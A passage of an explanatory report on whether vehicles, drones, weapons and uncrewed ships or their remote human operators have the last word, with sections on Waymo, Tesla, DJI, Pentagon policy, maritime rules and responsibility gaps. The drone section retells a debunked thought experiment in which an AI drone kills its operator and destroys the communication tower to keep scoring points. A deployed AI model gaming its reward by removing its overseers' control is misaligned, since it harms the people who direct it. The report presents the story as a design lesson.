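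The police issued twelve citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and Waymo finished installing a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November. A week later Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on the regulator's behalf whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin school district had requested after documenting 19 violations.

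So the car in the 12 January incident was running corrected software, and it did stop. Because it was uncertain, it then passed the decision to a human, who got it wrong. A company that fixed only the car's own decision-making would have missed this second way of breaking the same law.

The correction may also have fallen short in other ways. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November that NHTSA is investigating 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school-bus incidents it identified happened after the correction was in place. NHTSA wants to find out what caused them. If a large share began with a wrong answer from a remote human, better driving software alone would not prevent such incidents.

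Waymo responds that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and act on it, and schools were on summer holiday for part of that period.

### When the remote human drives

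Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA show what can go wrong when the human does more than advise. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* quotes the reports on three crashes:

| Date and place | Why the car needed help | What it hit under remote control | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | It would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
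| January 2026, Austin | A safety monitor asked for help with navigation | A temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | It had stopped on a dead-end road | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

Both Austin cars carried a safety monitor and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The Houston crash caused only property damage.

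All three cars were moving slower than the 10 mph limit in Tesla's letter. Such a limit makes crashes milder, because a car at 9 mph has 9 per cent of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph. It also shortens the distance the car covers before the remote driver can react. If the driver takes one second to react and the video and command take 0.4 seconds to travel, a car at 9 mph moves 5.6 m before the brakes come on and another 1.6 m while braking hard. At 2 mph, the limit on Waymo's tool, the car stops within about 1.3 m in total.

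But a speed cap doesn't control where the car goes, and a driver who steers towards a fence at 8 mph is well within the limit. To prevent that crash, the car would need something like the safety filters described earlier. Tesla's listed conditions for remote control include a stationary start, limits on speed and acceleration, a good connection and a vehicle in working order, but they don't mention a check for obstacles. Either the cars had no such check or it failed twice, once with a fence and once with a barricade.

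An override would probably have helped in these cases, because the car was no longer driving but still had cameras close to the fence. The hidden tree stump is a harder problem, and most of the benefit there came from the low speed.

Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, an analyst's blog post from 24 November, found two more crashes under remote control among the 43 robotaxi crashes that Tesla had reported since July 2025, bringing the total to five. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the human took over. In two, Tesla mentioned the remote driver only in the written description and not in the field that identifies who was operating the car, so anyone counting by that field alone would have missed them.

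The same analyst found no remote drivers in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, as one would expect from companies that don't let remote staff drive. This doesn't mean that the staff's advice is harmless. The Austin bus incident, for example, would not appear in a count of crashes because nobody crashed.

Tesla has not published how many times its staff have taken control remotely, so the share of interventions that end in a crash is unknown. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but those reports only cover collisions. Five crashes would be alarming if staff had taken control 50 times, but much less so if they had done it 50,000 times.

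Remote control may become more necessary. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger or police officer can't drive it away if it gets stuck across a junction. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified the car under the federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

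### What the companies kept to themselves

The senator asked the seven companies how often their vehicles request help and how often the human's input changes the vehicle's plan. None of them answered either question.

Their reasons vary. Waymo and Tesla call the information a trade secret, and Nuro warns that disclosing details could create security vulnerabilities. May Mobility argues that the numbers could mislead because companies count such sessions differently. Waymo adds that the number of requests is a poor measure of its car's abilities, because the car resolves most of them without help. That objection is reasonable, but Waymo could have reported how many requests a human answered.

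Motional came closest to answering. In 2022, about 90 per cent of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 per cent now. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around such obstacles, but it doesn't show whether they ask for help less often overall, because the share can fall while the total rises.

Waymo's staffing sets a rough upper limit on how often remote agents can advise its cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars that give over 400,000 rides a week. That is 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 106 seconds per ride. If an answer takes ten seconds, agents could give at most about ten per ride. The true number must be lower, since agents also wait for requests and deal with collisions, but it could be one per ride or one per hundred rides, so these figures don't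 show how heavily the cars rely on advice.

The companies also published no rejection rates, although the cars' right to reject advice is central to their case for safety. A rejection rate alone would not show how well this safeguard works. Suppose a company's cars receive 1,000 suggested paths, of which 20 are unsafe, and reject 50. The rejection rate is 5 per cent whether the cars rejected all 20 unsafe paths and 30 safe ones, or rejected 50 safe paths and drove all 20 unsafe ones. An outsider would also need to know how many unsafe paths the cars accepted, which a company could measure by deliberately sending its cars bad advice in simulation. Waymo states that it tests in every software release whether its system works as designed, which includes rejecting unsafe paths, but its letter contains no results.

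The senator's staff also criticised Waymo on two other points. It is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas, where about half of its agents work, and those agents need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo answers that they take drug tests, study local road rules and retrain every six months, and that only US staff handle the most complex tasks, such as collisions. Moving every agent to the United States would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin, which came from an agent in Michigan, though an American licence does show that its holder once learned American road rules.

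The senator's staff and the companies also disagree about what it means when a car that loses its connection pulls over. The staff see it as proof that the car depends on humans, while the companies cite it as evidence that the car is safe without them. Both can be true if the car needs a human to finish some trips but not to stop safely. The companies' position holds only if a car can always reach a safe place to stop, and the robotaxis stranded on elevated roads in Wuhan could not.

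### Who checks the arrangement

According to the senator's staff, no federal standards govern remote assistance. The companies rely on guidance from AVSC, the industry consortium. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme, observing training and daily work at one site, and confirmed that it followed the guidance. Such an audit covers procedures and training, but would not necessarily show how often trained agents make mistakes such as misreading a school bus.

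NHTSA has started work on federal rules for how automated vehicles behave. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, described a plan to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, with the aim of finishing before President Trump's term ends. The tests would have to include the remote human to catch a failure like the one in Austin, because a car that stops for a school bus and asks for help would do well in a test that ended when it asked.

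## Who has the last word over drones, combat aircraft and uncrewed ships?

A robotaxi requests advice from remote staff and may reject it, whereas a drone receives orders from its pilot. But even an ordinary camera drone will override some orders, for instance when its battery is low or an obstacle is in its way.

### Going home

The user manual for the Mavic 2, a camera drone from the Chinese company DJI, describes a return-home function that gives the pilot less control as the battery drains. When the charge is only just enough for the trip back, the pilot sees a warning, and the drone flies home after a ten-second countdown unless the pilot cancels. When the charge is only enough to descend from the current height, the drone lands where it is. The pilot can't cancel this landing but can still steer on the way down.

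These limits on the pilot's authority depend on what is still physically possible. At the first warning, the pilot may have a good reason to stay for another minute. By the second, the drone has to come down, and the pilot can only influence where it lands.

The pilot may also know that "home" is the wrong place. The drone records its home point at take-off. If it took off from a boat moving at 5 m/s, the boat will be 3 km away after ten minutes, and the drone will return to the recorded point and land in the water. To prevent this, the pilot has to cancel the return or update the home point beforehand.

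Drones also commonly return home when they lose the radio link. On many models the pilot can choose in advance whether the drone should return, land or hover, so the drone is following an earlier order. Pilots can often decide in advance whether to use obstacle avoidance too. A drone that brakes in front of a tree is overriding its pilot, but the pilot can usually turn this function off, and on many DJI models switching to the fast "sport" mode disables it.

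### From a locked gate to a warning sign

Geofencing compares the drone's satellite position with a map of closed airspace. Under DJI's old system, a drone would not take off inside a restricted zone, and it stopped at the edge if the pilot tried to fly in. A drone brakes for a tree because its sensors detect a danger, but geofencing relies only on the map and the drone's position, and it can't determine whether an airport has given the pilot permission.

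On 13 January 2025, DJI stopped enforcing these zones in the United States. DJI (2025) announced that its apps would replace its own zone data with official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and that restricted zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones". The pilot now gets a warning and can fly on. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones via software* reports that DJI had made the same change in several European countries during 2024, and that DJI had imposed the blocks voluntarily.

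Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* reports that DJI described the change as "placing control back in the hands of the drone operators", who bear the final responsibility under the law. DJI also pointed to Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone in flight and did not exist when the company introduced geofencing. Authorities can use it to find pilots who break the rules, so the manufacturer no longer has to stop them.

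The objection is that a warning doesn't stop anyone who ignores it. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) points out that pilots can bypass the warning, and mentions a DJI drone that had just hit a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles. That collision happened on 9 January, four days before DJI removed the blocks, so the removal didn't cause it. It is better evidence that the blocks had gaps. A geofence can only stop flights into zones in its data, and a temporary closure around a fire may be missing.

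To compare a warning with a hard block, suppose 100 pilots steer towards a closed zone. Ninety haven't noticed it, eight have permission and two don't care. If everyone reads the warning, the ninety turn back and the eight continue, but so do the two. A hard block stops the two as well, but it holds up the eight until DJI unlocks their drones, which is a serious problem if they are looking for a missing person. The block is therefore worth having only if the two reckless pilots might do more harm than delaying the eight would. That is probably the case near a runway, but probably not over an empty football ground.

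Under the old system, DJI had the last word. It chose the zones and decided who could enter them. The change returned that power to the pilot and left enforcement to the state.

### Flying out of sight

American law gives the pilot of a small commercial drone the last word. Part 107, the rule for most such flights, calls the remote pilot the "final authority" over the operation and requires the pilot to be able to direct the aircraft and, generally, to keep it in sight. *Beyond Line of Sight*, published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight.

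The FAA has proposed a separate rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, but it was not yet in force in early December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the final text since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the contents of the final text were not yet public. For now, Part 107 and the terms of each waiver determine how authority is divided.

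The August 2025 proposal would change that division considerably. AirData, a company that sells drone software, contrasts Part 107, under which an individual pilot flies by hand and is responsible for the flight, with Part 108, under which an organisation is responsible for highly automated flights by drones of up to 1,320 pounds. Autonomy Global (2025) describes two new jobs. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and for making sure staff are adequately trained, while flight coordinators oversee the flights within limits that the rule sets. Software would do most of the flying, and the person who notices a problem may no longer be the one responsible for it.

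Today a small drone must yield to every crewed aircraft. Ryan reports that the proposed rule would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to Part 108 drones in some circumstances. Exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport and aircraft in busy airspace around major airports.

A pilot may be unable to comply with such a rule. If a light aircraft at 50 m/s and a drone at 20 m/s approach each other head-on, and the pilot spots the drone 400 m away, they will meet in under six seconds. FAA guidance estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of the way. The drone's software would therefore often have to avoid the collision, even when the drone had the right of way, and it would have to detect the other aircraft without receiving a broadcast of its position. The FAA reopened public comments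 on these provisions in January 2026, and a later report by Congress's auditors found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

For American weapons, the main policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let the people commanding or operating a weapon apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sorts weapons by who selects the target:

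| Category | Who selects the target? | Must the operator be able to stop an attack in progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | No. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles |
| Autonomous | The weapon, after someone activates it | Not in general |
| Operator-supervised autonomous, a subclass of autonomous | The weapon | Yes, before the damage becomes unacceptable |

The directive allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, though most need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. People often describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported a defence official's assurance that a human is "always in the loop" under the policy, but the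 directive contains no such rule. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse the directive's categories.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose. According to a 2018 American government paper cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the right level of human judgement varies between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. A commander can also exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand.

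Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to spend twenty minutes searching a 2 km by 2 km square for enemy vehicles. Twelve minutes in, the commander learns that civilians are walking into the square. If the weapon is operator-supervised and the radio works, the operator can stop it. Otherwise, the only human judgement was made at launch, twelve minutes earlier. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers just over a kilometre in that time, so people who were just outside the square at launch could now be in the middle of it.

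The directive requires a weapon to break off an attack or get more input from the operator if it cannot finish within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. This rule wouldn't help in the twelfth minute, because the weapon is still inside its square and has eight minutes left. The directive also requires a way to switch off AI systems that behave in unintended ways, but this weapon is behaving as intended. The human has changed their mind, and the directive doesn't guarantee that the new decision will reach the weapon.

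The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" also does not settle the opposite disagreement, in which the operator orders an attack but the weapon's software identifies the target as an ambulance and refuses. The operator may have seen soldiers unloading mortar shells from the ambulance, or may have misread a blurred picture. A designer has to decide whether the operator can override the refusal, and one could use the phrase to argue for either answer.

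### Has anyone rewritten it?

President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required a review every year after that. The department's public website still has the January 2023 version.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), worried about the pace, wrote to ask the Defense Secretary how the department would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's bill keeps the phrase about appropriate judgement and adds "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". That would strengthen the case for holding a human responsible, but it wouldn't determine whose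 command prevails in flight. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American phrase with Britain's "appropriate human oversight", which also leaves that question open.

The June memorandum is much more definite about overrides by manufacturers. It requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a military AI system or block its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. That policy would rule out a geofence like DJI's old one, which the manufacturer controlled and could tighten at will.

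### Authority before launch and authority in flight

Autonomous drones have already killed people in an area that humans chose before launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a Ukrainian attack near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten drones killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI identified the targets and that his side knew everything in the selected area would be dead. An override in flight is hardly possible in such an attack, because people give all their commands before launch and the drones receive no later order that they could refuse.

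With larger uncrewed combat aircraft, more of the decision has so far been made during the flight. When the American company Anduril first flew its YFQ-44A, an uncrewed fighter for the US Air Force, in October 2025, the aircraft followed a mission plan, managed its own flight controls and throttle, and returned to land at the push of a button. A human watched and could step in. In December 2025, an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile. It manoeuvred into position by itself, but fired only after the crew of a radar aircraft had authorised the attack.

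These two aircraft flew in friendly airspace with working radio links. An aircraft that must get permission at the last moment depends on those links, and in a war the enemy will try to cut them.

### When the enemy cuts the link

A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal with radio noise. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 8 km from its pilot and 1 km from a jammer of the same power, the jammer's signal is 64 times as strong as the pilot's when it reaches the drone. The ratio gets worse as the drone approaches a defended target, so the pilot tends to lose control just before the attack. Hills and the curvature of the Earth also block radio contact with a drone flying low and far away.

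Its designers therefore have to decide beforehand what an armed drone does in the silence:

| After losing the link, the drone … | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| flies home | The enemy can send it away at will by jamming it |
| lands or circles | It may fall into enemy hands or run out of power |
| continues to the target the pilot chose | Nobody can call it off |
| looks for a target within a set area | Nobody checks the target or can call it off |

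In the first row, jamming effectively gives the enemy a veto. This is a strong military reason to choose one of the last two rows, and it explains why even armies that would rather keep decisions with people move them on board. Under the American directive, the third row is still semi-autonomous, because the human selected the target and the software only guides the drone to it. The fourth row is autonomous, which is a large legal and moral step even though the difference in software may be small.

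CSIS's July 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy* calls the link to the operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. It reports that target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine, but that one small strike drone still typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. A human therefore still usually makes the decision to strike, although the test near Bakhmut shows that this isn't always the case.

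The paper is less clear about how far full autonomy has spread. It says that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself, though Russia has come closest, but later argues that America must hurry because Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The paper aims to persuade the Pentagon to move faster, and the more cautious statement better fits its description of three to six people per drone.

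CSIS also argues that the directive should cover the software that assigns targets, as well as the drones that hit them. Suppose a program picks twenty targets from thousands of images and sends each one to a different pilot. Each pilot controls a drone and can refuse the target, but never sees the targets the program left out and may have little time to question the one assigned. The House Armed Services Committee has a similar concern, and its bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

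Drones can also resist jamming without more autonomy. Both sides in Ukraine fly some that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands that radio jammers can't block. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but if it holds, the pilot keeps control until the end of the flight.

### The drone that did not kill its operator

In 2023, newspapers around the world reported that an American military drone had turned on its operator in a simulation. The story came from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, and it killed its operator because the operator sometimes forbade attacks that would have earned it points. After its trainers taught it not to kill the operator, he said, it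 destroyed the tower that transmitted the operator's orders.

No such simulation took place. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running such a test.

As a thought experiment, it does illustrate a real design error. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids three of the attacks. The drone earns 70 points if it obeys and 100 if it kills the operator. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator lowers that 100 to 50, so obeying is better. But the drone can still earn 100 by destroying the tower, which carries no penalty.

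The last step works only if the drone is allowed to attack when it receives no instructions. If each attack needs fresh approval, destroying the tower earns the drone no points. But requiring approval also lets an enemy stop an attack by jamming the link. A designer who removes the requirement to defeat jamming also removes a protection against a badly chosen goal, and should then make sure that the drone gains nothing from losing contact.

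### The master of an empty ship

At sea, the ship's master traditionally has the last word. SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, forbids the owner or anyone else to stop the master from taking a decision the master judges necessary for safety. An uncrewed ship raises the question of whether that protection also applies against the ship's own software.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous cargo ships. It scheduled a voluntary version for adoption in May 2026 and plans a mandatory one to take effect in 2032. The IMO bodies preparing the code agreed that every such ship should have a human master, however autonomous it is. The master need not be on board but should be able to intervene when necessary. Under certain conditions, one master may be responsible for several ships, though each ship has only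 one master at a time.

This principle is a clearer answer than "appropriate levels of human judgment". If the software steers to starboard and the master judges that the ship must go to port, the master should be able to override the software. The software may still act first, and it may act alone while the master is busy elsewhere. But a safety filter that silently cancelled the master's order would defeat the principle's purpose, even if the control room had a button marked "intervene".

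Ships also leave more time for a human decision than cars or aircraft do. Two ships three nautical miles apart, approaching head-on at 12 knots each, would meet in about seven and a half minutes. A one-second satellite delay hardly matters, and the software can prompt the master and wait for a reply. But a large ship needs much of that time to turn or stop, and a master in charge of three ships may have two that need attention at once.

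Operators also lose the power to intervene when the connection fails. A ship that loses its connection in a busy strait can't just stop, because a drifting ship endangers others and may run aground. It has to follow a plan that people approved earlier, such as continuing slowly to open water or anchoring, and the master has no other control over it until the link returns.

Naval vessels fall outside this arrangement because SOLAS doesn't apply to warships. An armed uncrewed ship in the US Navy comes under Directive 3000.09, which excludes unarmed platforms. If the ship is unarmed, neither SOLAS nor the directive determines whether its remote crew can overrule the automated steering.

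## Who is accountable when the vehicle has overruled the operator?

The master of an uncrewed ship stays responsible for it while the software steers. That is fair as long as the master can correct the software, but much less fair if the software cancels the master's order and the ship then runs aground. People normally answer for what they could foresee and prevent, and the operator, the vehicle's owner and its manufacturer could each have foreseen and prevented different things before an override.

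### Four cases in a freight depot

Suppose a remote operator guides an uncrewed truck around a freight depot, and the truck's software can override the operator's commands.

- Right override: the operator orders the truck forward, but its laser scanner detects a worker crouching outside the camera's view. The truck brakes hard. The worker is safe, but a crate falls off and breaks.
- Wrong override: the operator has the truck on a safe course. The software mistakes a shadow for a wall and swerves into a worker.
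- Wrong command obeyed: the operator orders the truck forward without noticing a worker in its path. The scanner misses the worker too, and the truck hits them.
- Right command blocked: a warehouse is on fire, and the operator orders the truck out of the fire engine's way. The software mistakes smoke for a solid obstacle and refuses to move.

| Case | Operator | Owner | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
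| Right override | Could not see the worker | Knew the camera had blind spots, and chose how to secure the load | Decided how hard the truck brakes |
| Wrong override | Knew the course was safe, but had almost no time to act | Could have learned of earlier false alarms and withdrawn the truck | Could measure the false-alarm rate and change the software |
| Wrong command obeyed | Could have looked more carefully | Controlled training, staffing and the state of the cameras | Could measure how often the scanner misses people |
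| Right command blocked | Knew the truck had to move, but could only repeat the order or call for help | Could have had someone on site to move the truck by hand | Could have tested the scanner in smoke, and decided whether the operator can insist |

In the wrong override, the operator knew more than the software but had too little time to use that knowledge. If the truck was moving at 5 m/s and the worker was 4 m away, the truck hit the worker 0.8 seconds after swerving. If the video and the command were each delayed by 0.2 seconds and the operator needed a second to react, a correction would have arrived after 1.4 seconds. A cancel button would not have helped, but it would have made the operator appear to be in control.

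A correct override can hide an operator's mistake. If the worker had been in plain view, the operator would have made the same error as in the third case, and only the scanner would have prevented an injury. An owner who investigates only accidents would never learn of the error.

The blocked command is easy to overlook for a different reason. The truck didn't hit anything, and the harm happened elsewhere, in a building that burned for three minutes longer. Nobody will ask who was responsible until someone connects that harm with the truck.

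### Does an unpredictable machine leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it, and that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully do so when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. He concluded that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm these machines cause. In the depot, the wrong override is the best candidate for a gap, because the operator ordered something else and no engineer chose that particular swerve.

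Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He considers three candidates for blame when such a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target. The commander who sent it did not control its choice. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow also holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

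Matthias's second premise fits many vehicles poorly. A robotaxi company typically tests a version of its software before installing it across the fleet, so the software does not change itself on the road. A large neural network can still behave in ways its makers did not expect, but they can often predict how frequently this will happen. Suppose the depot truck makes one false swerve per 100,000 km, and 500 such trucks each drive 20,000 km a year. The manufacturer cannot predict when or where each swerve will happen, but it can expect about a hundred a year. It can answer for its decision to sell the trucks despite that risk.

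Sven Nyholm denies that such vehicles act alone in the relevant sense. He argues that an automated car works under the supervision of people who set its goals and can stop or change it, so responsibility stays with them. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, a reply to Nyholm, discusses two 2016 crashes that he used as examples. Google accepted partial responsibility when its car hit a bus. After a fatal crash on Autopilot, Tesla pointed to its customers' duty to assume "control and responsibility". Both companies promised to update their software. A company that can quickly change how all its cars behave has a good deal of control over them, even if it tells its customers that they are in control.

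In their work on military robots, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that there may be deaths for which nobody is to blame, but deny that this is a special problem. Engineers build bridges to a tolerable level of risk, and if a properly built bridge collapses in a freak storm, perhaps nobody did wrong. Somebody is still responsible for setting the tolerable level. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* likewise assumes that the cars will crash less often and less severely than average drivers, because otherwise nobody should allow them on the road.

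The critics' argument is weakest when responsibility is spread across many people. If two hundred engineers, testers and managers each contributed a little to a false swerve, there may be no one who deserves punishment. John Danaher calls this a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but there is no suitable person to punish. The argument for a gap is much weaker for compensation, because a company can pay for harm even if none of its employees behaved badly. People who want someone to punish may pick the operator simply because the operator was closest.

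### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls that danger a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, public accounts focused on the people at the controls, although confusing instruments or automation had contributed.

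In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its software was driving and a back-up driver sat at the wheel. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The back-up driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The case also shows a limit of Elish's idea, because calling an operator a crumple zone doesn't establish that they were innocent. The driver's job was to watch the road, and she wasn't doing it, so she deserved some of the blame. Whether an operator is to blame depends on what they could have done in the time available with the information on their screen. The depot operator in the wrong override couldn't have done anything, while the one who ordered the truck towards a visible worker could easily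 have done better.

### How people divide the blame

Awad and Levine (2020) tested whether the public shifts blame towards the human. They ran five studies in which people in the United States read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. In most versions the car had two drivers, a main driver and a second one that monitored the first and could step in. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

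In the first study, 786 online volunteers each read about one kind of car and judged two crashes. In one, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. In the other, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver did not step in. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the paper, give the full averages, which combine the ratings for blame and causation:

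| Main driver | What happened | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | The machine wrongly overrode the human | 19 | 84 |
| Human | The human erred and the machine did not step in | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | The human wrongly overrode the machine | 87 | 16 |
| Machine | The machine erred and the human did not step in | 73 | 57 |

The first row corresponds to the depot's wrong override, and people blamed the machine for it almost exactly as much as they blamed a human who did the same thing. The second row closely matches the case in which the vehicle obeyed a wrong command. Both drivers made a mistake, but the human received 24 more points of blame than the machine. The machine was blamed less because its partner was human. When both drivers were machines, each received about 68 points for the same behavior.

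A second study compared cars controlled jointly by a human and a machine with cars that had a single driver. When a machine drove alone and killed a pedestrian by staying on course, people rated its blame at 76. When a human on board could also have prevented the crash, the machine's rating fell to between 49 and 60. This is fairly direct evidence for a crumple zone, since adding a human was enough to reduce the blame placed on the machine.

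The size of the effect is less certain. When both drivers erred, humans got about 17 points more than machines on a 100-point scale in the first two studies. The gap was 11 points when 375 people read the story as a realistic newspaper article, and under 3 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people did. The last difference is statistically significant but would be unlikely to decide a court case. The gap may have been larger in the earlier studies because their online volunteers were unusual. The two newspaper studies did not include wrong overrides, so they do not show whether the large gap between 84 and 19 would also shrink.

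Other experiments have had different results. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people stories about a car that drove itself for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and signalled the driver to take over at once. The driver failed and the car crashed. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to prevent the crash, but this made no measurable difference to how much responsibility they assigned. On a 100-point scale, they held the driver more responsible than the car by about 65 points and more responsible than the manufacturer by about 56. It also didn't matter whether the driver had chosen to read the news or had drifted into a daydream.

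By contrast, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. These findings are compatible if people judge a machine harshly when it drives alone but hold the human responsible when there is one.

All of these experiments placed the human in the car. People might blame a remote operator less, because the operator has a worse view and a delayed connection, or more, because the operator is a paid professional who is in no danger. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), which surveys fire service personnel, draws on earlier research to suggest that blame depends on how foreseeable the harm seems as well as on physical control. If so, people may blame a remote operator for taking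 on work that the operator should have known was risky, even if the operator could do nothing at the moment of the crash. Somebody should test this, which would only require moving the human in the same stories to a control room and adding a version in which the machine blocks a correct command.

Participants in these studies learn from the story who made which mistake. After a real crash, people have only what the vehicle recorded and what the company releases. The public can't blame the machine for a wrong override if it looks like a steering error by the operator.

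Awad and Levine also worry that if people blame the machine for a wrong override, a driver may learn to leave the override alone rather than risk making a second mistake by correcting it. A remote operator with a cancel button has the same reason not to press it.

### Control without a hand on the joystick

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control," neither of which requires anyone to be steering.

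The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If those reasons or facts were different, its behaviour should change to match. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for the result.

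By this standard, a right override can leave a system under human control even though it cancels an operator's command. When the truck overrides its operator to avoid the crouching worker, it does what everyone involved wants. If it obeyed the wrong command, it would fail the tracking condition because it would not be responding to the worker's presence. The battery robot in the French experiment met the condition only partly, because its rule responded to its users' wish not to lose the robot but not to the value of the reading. Most of the operators did not understand what was happening at the time, so under the tracing condition any responsibility for the trip home leads back to the people who wrote the rule.

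Tracking doesn't rank the reasons of the people involved, so when those reasons conflict, it cannot settle whose the robot should serve. For example, the operator may want the reading while the owner may want the robot back. The account also gives no measure of how much responsiveness is enough, which a designer needs to know when to stop testing.

A company could also abuse the tracing condition by appointing a "responsible person" who has studied the system and signed the forms but has no power to change it. That person would appear to satisfy the condition but would in practice be a crumple zone, taking the blame when the system fails. A fair version would also require that the person had the time, information and authority to act on what they understood.

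### Germany: the car must refuse, and the human can always stop it

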